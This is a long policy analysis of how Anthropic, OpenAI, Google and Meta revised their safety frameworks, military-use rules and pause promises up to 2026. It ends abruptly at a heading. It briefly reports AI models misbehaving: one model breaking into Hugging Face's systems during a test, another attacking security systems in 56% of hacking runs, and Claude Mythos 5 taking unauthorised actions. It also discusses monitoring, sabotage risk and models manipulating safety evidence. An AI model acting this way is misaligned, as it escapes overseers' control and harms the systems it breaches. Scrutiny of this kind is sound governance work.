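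Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on competitors. Reviewers for the institute's index called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's argument is a good reason to want rules that bind every developer, but a less convincing reason to let each developer decide for itself when its competitors' actions release it from a promise.

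### How a definition can change the rule

Many duties in a safety framework apply once a model has a specified dangerous capability. A company can change when such a duty starts by redefining the capability, without rewriting the duty. For example, the duties to delay described above apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold also makes outside review compulsory if Anthropic redacts important parts of the published Risk Report.

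One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In version 3.0, this could have meant doubling either the progress itself or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In July Anthropic decided that it would not count if AI tools greatly sped up research but progress would otherwise have slowed down.

Suppose, for example, that the fastest sustained progress before AI tools mattered was 10 units a year, and that progress would now have fallen to 4 without them but is back at 10 with them. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would have been. But the threshold is 20, because the pace has to be double both the old record and what Anthropic would expect without AI.

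Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is not good evidence of that. The definition also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, which makes the threshold easier to reach. So the revision is defensible, and Anthropic announced and explained it. But someone who knew only that Anthropic had special duties for models that automate its research could not have told from those duties that they might now start later.

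Anthropic made an even smaller edit in May 2025 to its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models. It amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the people it had to guard against. Before that, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard kept its name, and Anthropic still had to meet it. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question came mostly from elsewhere.

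Redefinition can also remove a danger from a framework. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered models that might become extraordinarily persuasive. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced five criteria for the dangers it would track. One was severity, which required that thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and left it to other policies, including its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found the argument unconvincing. OpenAI's own model o3 did too, and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

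A year later, OpenAI's other framework brought back a related danger, "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections, though the company calls its approach exploratory. This framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people and did little other damage would therefore meet this threshold but not the other framework's definition of severe harm.

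Sometimes a company leaves part of a rule blank and fills it in later. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the highest danger level, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was already Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by 18 August the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and published a blog post setting out the safeguards it considered necessary.

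OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate, so it can end a halt by specifying them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be in its safeguards. The framework still seems to have had some influence in August, when OpenAI accepted real costs and delays. But OpenAI might have slowed down anyway, because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

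How well a promise is protected also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic keeps many of its concrete safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is "subject to change" and doesn't require a board vote to revise. The company promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Moving a goal from the policy to the roadmap would therefore make it easier to change, even if the wording stayed the same.

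### Changing the texts that shape a model

A revision to a model behaviour document can change what a company trains its models to do, so notice has to come before training to matter. By the time the company publishes the new text, a model may already have learned from it.

Safety frameworks depend on these documents too. OpenAI says one safeguard it could rely on for a highly capable model is a Model Spec that rules out dangerous behaviour. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development records for, among other things, training data inconsistent with Claude's constitution. If Anthropic amended the constitution first, the search might not flag data that conflicted with the earlier version.

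The approval rules for the safety frameworks do not cover the constitution or the Model Spec. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but thezvi has complained that Anthropic has not said who must approve amendments to the constitution. OpenAI's review process covers proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework. A change to the Model Spec might reach the Safety Advisory Group indirectly, if it altered a model so much that OpenAI had to reassess its safeguards, but the group could only make a recommendation.

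OpenAI welcomes public discussion of the Model Spec, and that discussion may well improve the document, but taking part does not give anyone a vote on what it says.

Anthropic could also ask Claude for advice, for whom Askell and Carlsmith primarily wrote the constitution. It already asks Claude to comment on related questions. The August Risk Report contains Claude's review of the company's assessment of how likely its models are to cause harm by pursuing the wrong goals. The chief executive and the RSO still decide whether the assessment is adequate.

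Giving Claude more than an advisory role in revising its constitution would be risky. Anthropic trains Claude and can influence what it agrees to, so Claude's consent would be weak evidence that a change was good. Anthropic also warns that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. If training had given a model bad goals, a veto would let it block the correction.

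## How Google, OpenAI and Meta have changed their principles and rules

Google, OpenAI and Meta have all relaxed published limits on military uses of their AI since the start of 2024, and none has restored the old limit. They differed in how much they told the public. OpenAI has also revised its safety framework, and in August 2026 it slowed some of its work in circumstances the framework had anticipated.

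### Google's list of things it would not build

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees learned of the project in early 2018, thousands signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse. Within a week its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's first AI principles.

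They included a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The list therefore limited what Google would build without ruling out any customers. In December 2022, while the list was in force, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

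On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these principles with its present ones, which have no list of prohibitions. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. One of the four prohibitions thus survives as an aim, but the specific ones on weapons and surveillance are gone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced the new principles in a blog post that did not mention the list's removal, but journalists noticed it the same day.

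Hassabis and Manyika's reason for the new approach was that countries were competing for leadership in AI and democracies ought to win. That is an argument for doing more military work, but it does not explain why Google also needed to drop its promise about surveillance.

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and some of Google's own staff objected, but Google did not bring the list back. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for its staff. After a protest in 2018, the Pentagon had lost a supplier and Google had written the list, but the 2025 protests had no effect that outsiders could see.

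### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and, as a separate item, "military and warfare". The new version banned using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. It did not mention the military. In its changelog, OpenAI described the new rules only as clearer and more specific to each service. Two days later, the public learned from the news site The Intercept that the ban on military use had been removed.

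OpenAI first explained that it wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. After the story came out, it added that the old wording left unclear whether some useful national security work was allowed, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. The later explanation is much more informative and a decent reason to make an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI had removed the whole item.

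Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly disallowed military work, whereas the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. OpenAI did not restore the ban. It announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril in December 2024 to improve defences against drones, and got its own Pentagon contract in June 2025.

OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings without announcing it, and outsiders found the change by comparing the forms. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The shorter wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so OpenAI may have just been tidying up. But the change removed the references to safety and independence from profit while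 OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit company.

### What OpenAI changed in its safety framework

OpenAI was more open about its Preparedness Framework. It announced the April 2025 version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the new version came with a list of changes. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these were the first changes since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

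| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Only if risk is medium or lower once safeguards are in place | Highly capable models allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing it further | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to high or lower | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Critical level for cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
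| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before covered releases, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Versions tuned for misuse | Always test them | Tune according to the access that attackers would have |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and testers are available |

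The change to the release rule attracted the most attention, but it was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model with more than a medium risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk one. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very dangerous model if it believed its filters worked well enough. It could also have met the limit by restricting the model to trusted users. In 2025, OpenAI removed the named level that the remaining risk had to fall to. It explained that it had dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in how it ran the framework.

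The changes to testing are harder to defend. OpenAI argued that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. That may justify running fewer slow, expensive tests, but it is a weaker reason for making outside checks optional. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He said OpenAI no longer required tests of specially tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. If he is right, even an announced revision can include undisclosed changes.

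Parts of OpenAI's revision were stricter. It added safeguards against a model acting on its own bad goals inside the company, which the 2023 version barely covered. It also made the Critical level for cybersecurity easier to reach. Perhaps no model will ever be able to break into all software, but about sixteen months after the revision, a model could break into many well-protected systems.

OpenAI did not go back on any of this, but the new safeguards soon led to a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model at the High level for cybersecurity, without the protections against misbehaviour that the framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed that reading. The framework's wording gives some support to each side. Its list of safeguards requires these protections for large-scale internal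 use of any model at that level, but its description of the danger refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. A company can avoid revising its text if the wording is loose enough to support two readings.

### The pause of August 2026

The 2023 framework included a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a model would become Critical for cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI had much less warning with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it had concluded the night before, based on tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

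The simplest account of what followed is that OpenAI rated a model Critical and therefore stopped a large training run. OpenAI's own posts confirm that it held back a large run, but they put the events in a different order:

1. By late July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, and then let tasks resume one by one.
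2. After this incident, it paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
3. On 7 August it also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
4. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
5. On 28 August it restarted that run.
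6. On 1 September it formally rated Astra Critical, and judged in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release.
7. On 3 September it released the model, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

The formal rating came four days after the large run had restarted, so it cannot have stopped the run. If the framework had an effect, it was earlier, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out that rating.

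There is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's preparedness framework led it to slow the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, and a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. OpenAI has since promised to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". The company also says that one precaution began with the finding about Astra's cyber capabilities. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests.

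The two-week pause looks more like a response to the break-in. It covered other models as well as Astra, and OpenAI says it paused after the Hugging Face incident to give itself time to secure its training systems. Altman's explanation on X was broader and didn't depend on having a framework. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

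OpenAI also did not do quite what the framework says. The framework requires a halt for a Critical model, but OpenAI went on training and testing at a smaller scale. For a model that is only forecast to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards, not a halt, and it would not have required OpenAI to pause work on other models. Most likely, the framework led to the stricter controls on Astra and the break-in led to the wider pause. Both seem to have affected the large run, since OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for slowing down.

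Fortune (2026) called the slowdown the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI used the time to collect evidence. In one test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for the older model. These are large improvements, but other safeguards would still have to catch about one in twelve such requests. OpenAI ran the tests, chose the standard and decided that Astra had met it.

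Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the rule should have applied sooner. He told Fortune (2026) in July that the model behind the break-in looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. OpenAI says Astra was the first model it placed at that level. If Calvin is right, the framework failed to stop a dangerous model in July, then helped to slow another in August, after an accident had made the danger clear.

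OpenAI released Astra before it had finished rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework that would put such practices in writing. Meanwhile, its conditions for restarting a run were stricter in practice than in its published framework.

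### Meta's exceptions

Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Its usage policy for Llama prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta said it would nevertheless make the models available to US defence and national security agencies, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the offer to allied governments. Meta kept the general prohibition and made exceptions to it, so anyone who read only the policy would have missed the change.

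Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world's standard ahead of Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an old version of Llama. Meta said this breached its policy, but a company has little control over a model once people have downloaded it. The ban on military use was therefore keeping out American agencies that respected the licence without stopping researchers linked to the Chinese army. This is a better argument for relaxing a rule than Google or OpenAI offered, though it applies only to downloadable models.

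The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to the whole industry's shift towards military work, which they described as an emerging source of harm. Meta has not withdrawn its exceptions.

Meta has both strengthened and weakened its safety framework. In the first version, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce, and not to release a model one risk level below that. But a model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model might not count if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its five criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

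By June 2026 Meta had published a fuller framework. The Future of Life Institute said it explained in more detail how things could go wrong, and the institute's reviewers noted new provisions on losing control of a model. The reviewers also counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or abandoned a promise to pause unilaterally. A framework can become more thorough while its central promise gets weaker, and a reader who judges it only by its thoroughness would miss the weakening.

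### Promises to the White House

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were among seven companies that made eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) and to help people recognise AI-generated content. A company's management can rewrite its own principles, but it could not rewrite these commitments on its own.

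In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study for the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their eight commitments. They used a detailed scoring scheme that awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did poorly on giving outsiders a way to report flaws.

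The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero for security may still have protected its models well. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a company can describe its general approach without helping thieves. If it says nothing, the public cannot tell whether it kept its promises. OpenAI's high score likewise shows that it was good at publishing evidence, but other companies may have been just as careful or more so.

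In early March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed these commitments without announcement from the part of its website where it reports on safety. President Trump had taken office six weeks earlier and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. After the technology news site TechCrunch reported the removal, Anthropic said that it remained committed to the promises and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

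This is the clearest case so far of outside monitoring forcing a company to respond. A small group compared two versions of a page, a journalist asked about the difference, and Anthropic restated its promise in public. The promise was also easy to restate, because Anthropic said it was already doing what the commitments required, and there is no sign that a customer was waiting to pay for their removal. The Intercept noticed OpenAI's military revision just as quickly, but OpenAI kept the revision.

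Software can now compare versions of a page, but people still have to judge which changes matter. On 11 August 2026, the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The change was a link to a different featured article, and the tracker rated it low in severity. Someone has to search hundreds of entries like this to find the one missing sentence about warfare.

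### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of companies' promises is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Its panel consisted of Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, and six academics: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute added an indicator for military use in this edition. The index relied on public material up to 3 June and on a survey, which five companies answered.

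Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+. The panel's most important finding for published principles was that these four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic's rewriting of its RSP was the best-known example. Several companies had recently said they would support a general pause, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out that each wanted others to stop at the same time and none had committed to going first. Within weeks after the index was published, OpenAI did hold back some of its own work while its rivals carried on.

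There are grounds for objecting to the grades besides the panel's known worries about advanced AI. Mistral, the French developer that came last, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises open models, which businesses can download and fit with their own safety controls. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a C reflects a missing audit and how much reflects a reviewer's general alarm.

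The institute also overstates its case in places. It includes Google among the companies that had banned military applications, although Google's 2018 principles allowed much military work.

None of this seriously undermines the finding about pauses, because readers can check it against the companies' own documents. "Weakened" is accurate for OpenAI. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI kept its rule for Critical models but replaced a fixed ceiling on the remaining risk with its own judgment of what is sufficient, and added a competitor clause.

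The table below sorts the changes by how openly the company made them, which way they went, and whether the company later reversed them.

| Change | Silent or announced? | Looser or tighter? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google adopts its list of banned applications, 2018 | Announced | Tighter | Yes, in 2025 |
| Google drops the list, February 2025 | New principles announced, loss of the list not mentioned | Looser | No |
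| OpenAI drops its military ban, January 2024 | Dated, but not described | Looser | No |
| OpenAI shortens its mission in tax filings | Silent | Looser | No |
| OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Announced, reportedly with an omission | Mostly looser, tighter on misbehaving models | No, but a rewrite is under way |
| OpenAI adds safeguards during training, August 2026 | Announced | Tighter | No, though the large run resumed |
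| Meta lets defence agencies use Llama, November 2024 | Announced | Looser, by exception | No |
| Meta expands its safety framework, by June 2026 | Published | Broader coverage, weaker promise to pause | No |
| Anthropic removes the White House commitments from its site, March 2025 | Silent | Looser on paper | Yes, it reaffirmed them after the removal came to light |

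## How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023 and has dated and logged every revision, which makes the policy the industry's best-documented case of transparent revision. In February 2026, Anthropic openly used the same process to remove the policy's central promise to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. That November, it delayed training its next model, although it seems no rule required the delay.

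### Nine versions in three years

Version 1.0, published in September 2023, was built on if-then rules. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place, or pause if they were not ready. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, to be filled in once it understood the dangers better. It hoped governments would be helping by then.

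The table sorts the main changes since then. The quotations are Anthropic's, mostly from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tighter | "We added a new threshold" |
| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided triggers more tests, where it used to trigger stricter safeguards | Looser | "Rather than triggering higher safety standards automatically" |
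| 2.0 | Describes the results that safeguards must achieve, with fewer specific controls | Looser | "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" |
| 2.0 | Lengthens the interval between tests to six months | Looser | "this was previously three months" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that help moderately resourced states build weapons | Tighter | "We have added a new capability threshold" |
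| 2.1 | Drops a duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | "We have decided not to maintain a commitment" |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Removes more insiders from the security standard | Looser | "excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry | Looser | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
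| 3.0 | Requires Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Tighter | "another new requirement" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Notes that Anthropic may pause when no rule requires it | Clarifying | "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" |
| 3.1 | Counts only faster progress, not more productive staff, towards the AI research threshold | Looser | "some substantive changes" |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | "gives the LTBT the power to approve" |
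| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Clarifying, by Anthropic's account | "to better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excludes steady progress from the AI research threshold, however much AI contributes to it | Looser | "We would not" (consider it crossed) |
| 3.4 | Makes Anthropic disclose when it has redacted a public report | Tighter | "requires us to publicly disclose" |

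Anthropic loosened more rules than it tightened, but the changes differ so much in importance that the kind of rule matters more than the count. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic added to the list of dangers that would require safeguards. In 2026 the rules it tightened were mainly about reporting and review, while most of those it loosened were about when it has to act.

Anthropic logs changes to the policy both in the policy itself and on its website, and the two logs don't always match. On the website, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It mentions only in the policy's log that it also dropped an older commitment to define the tests for the next danger level by the time it built models at the current one. Its reason, that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, was sensible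 enough, but someone who read only the website would not have known the commitment was gone. Anthropic also provided no redline for that version, although it did for version 2.2 and for all four revisions since version 3.0.

### Rules that changed when they began to matter

After missing a testing deadline by three days in 2024, as described earlier, Anthropic disclosed the miss and doubled the interval between tests. Rushed testing is a good reason for a longer interval, but a three-day miss hardly shows that the interval had to double. A second trigger limits the risk of waiting longer, because Anthropic also had to test again if a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold.

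In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported a more serious lapse. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic judged the risk to be low and began tracking such gaps. Its openness helped here, because outsiders could hardly have discovered the lapse themselves and would not have found it by comparing versions of the policy.

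The May 2025 change to the security standard is harder to judge because Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required Anthropic to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic may well be right that the danger came mostly from elsewhere, chiefly from users who had found a way around the model's filters. But it could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last revised the list of attackers that the standard covered. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic discovering in May that it could not meet the wider standard by the release date.

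Something similar happened the following year. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to document a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing bad goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done much of the work the rule would have required.

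None of this proves bad faith, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. But that is also when they first have to give something up to follow it, and an honest changelog will look much the same whether they revised the rule to fix a flaw or to avoid that sacrifice.

### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy opened with a promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise appears in both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks every leading developer should do.

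The lists differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal it, that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that it has no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, keep searchable records of its development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. Anthropic is asking the industry for results but committing itself to activities, so it could carry out the whole plan and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

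Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had, and that it promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. The rewrite changed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to begin from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but it now begins from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

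Anthropic still promises to delay in the two competitive situations described earlier. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay. In all other cases, it now says it "would strongly consider pausing".

Version 3.0 also drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with hacking, which Anthropic had previously listed as a capability it was actively assessing. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these dangers likely to be catastrophic. If so, later events cast doubt on that judgement about hacking. Within six months OpenAI had held back a model because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July,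 according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of them, the model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

### Risk Reports and the roadmap

In place of the old promise, Anthropic took on new duties to inform the public. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report in which it estimates the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It must acknowledge a serious risk even if other companies' models would pose much the same danger without Anthropic's. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way.

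Anthropic has used these reports to disclose embarrassing facts. In August it revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). It also downgraded its verdict from February. Such filters are among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to maintain, although it allows exemptions for trusted users. A promise to pause would probably not have led Anthropic to disclose this.

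The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, is a weaker replacement. Anthropic says the old policy forced it to develop better filters, because staff had to treat them as a condition for launching a model. It hopes that public goals will apply similar pressure. But the old rule was effective because a launch depended on it, and missing a goal does not block a launch. Goals can also be easy to meet. By 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic had completed two of them, which were to write an internal report and to launch some security research projects. It replaced the second with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should measure progress better.

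Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". It sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact, and it must seek outside review only under narrow conditions. They suggested firmer promises that would impose little burden, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have made either promise regardless of what its rivals did, but none of its four later revisions includes one.

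### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic argued that the old policy could not continue, for three reasons. First, the policy's thresholds had proved vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the American government had come to care more about competition than about safety. Third, nobody could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

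Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It says it chose not to because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for this, since few outsiders would have noticed a low standard and the removal of the promise was widely noticed.

These difficulties might have led to a long pause, and Anthropic's main argument is that a long pause by one company would do more harm than good, because careless developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is weak for short pauses. In the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for a matter of weeks, and at the end of November Amodei still thought that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. A company can evidently pause briefly without losing its place. The argument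 is much stronger for a pause that lasts until Anthropic can keep out the best intelligence services, which might take years. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, but version 3.0 contains no such promise.

The argument is compatible with Anthropic's belief in a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to its rivals. Amodei says these effects are "very strong", and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Rivals who copy those practices might also copy a pause, but they are more likely to copy something easy that attracts staff than something that sets their work back by months. Together, the two beliefs imply that the race to the top works least well for the most burdensome precautions.

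Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued, as mentioned earlier, that the old policy pressured Anthropic not to find danger. This is a real problem, but it affects any rule with serious consequences. A company can solve it by removing the consequences, as Anthropic did, or by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after a closer look. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use an exception in the text to carry on, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, since they had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause. That view is reasonable if Anthropic would otherwise have broken the promise. But a doubtful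 promise can still be useful. Williams and Freund themselves note that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted intense scrutiny under the old policy, and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk will not.

They also worried that other companies would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They argued that if Anthropic believed only collective action could work, it should have been lobbying harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely. By November Amodei was publishing his own outline for a federal law, so Anthropic has at least moved towards what its argument implied.

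### What the old text allowed

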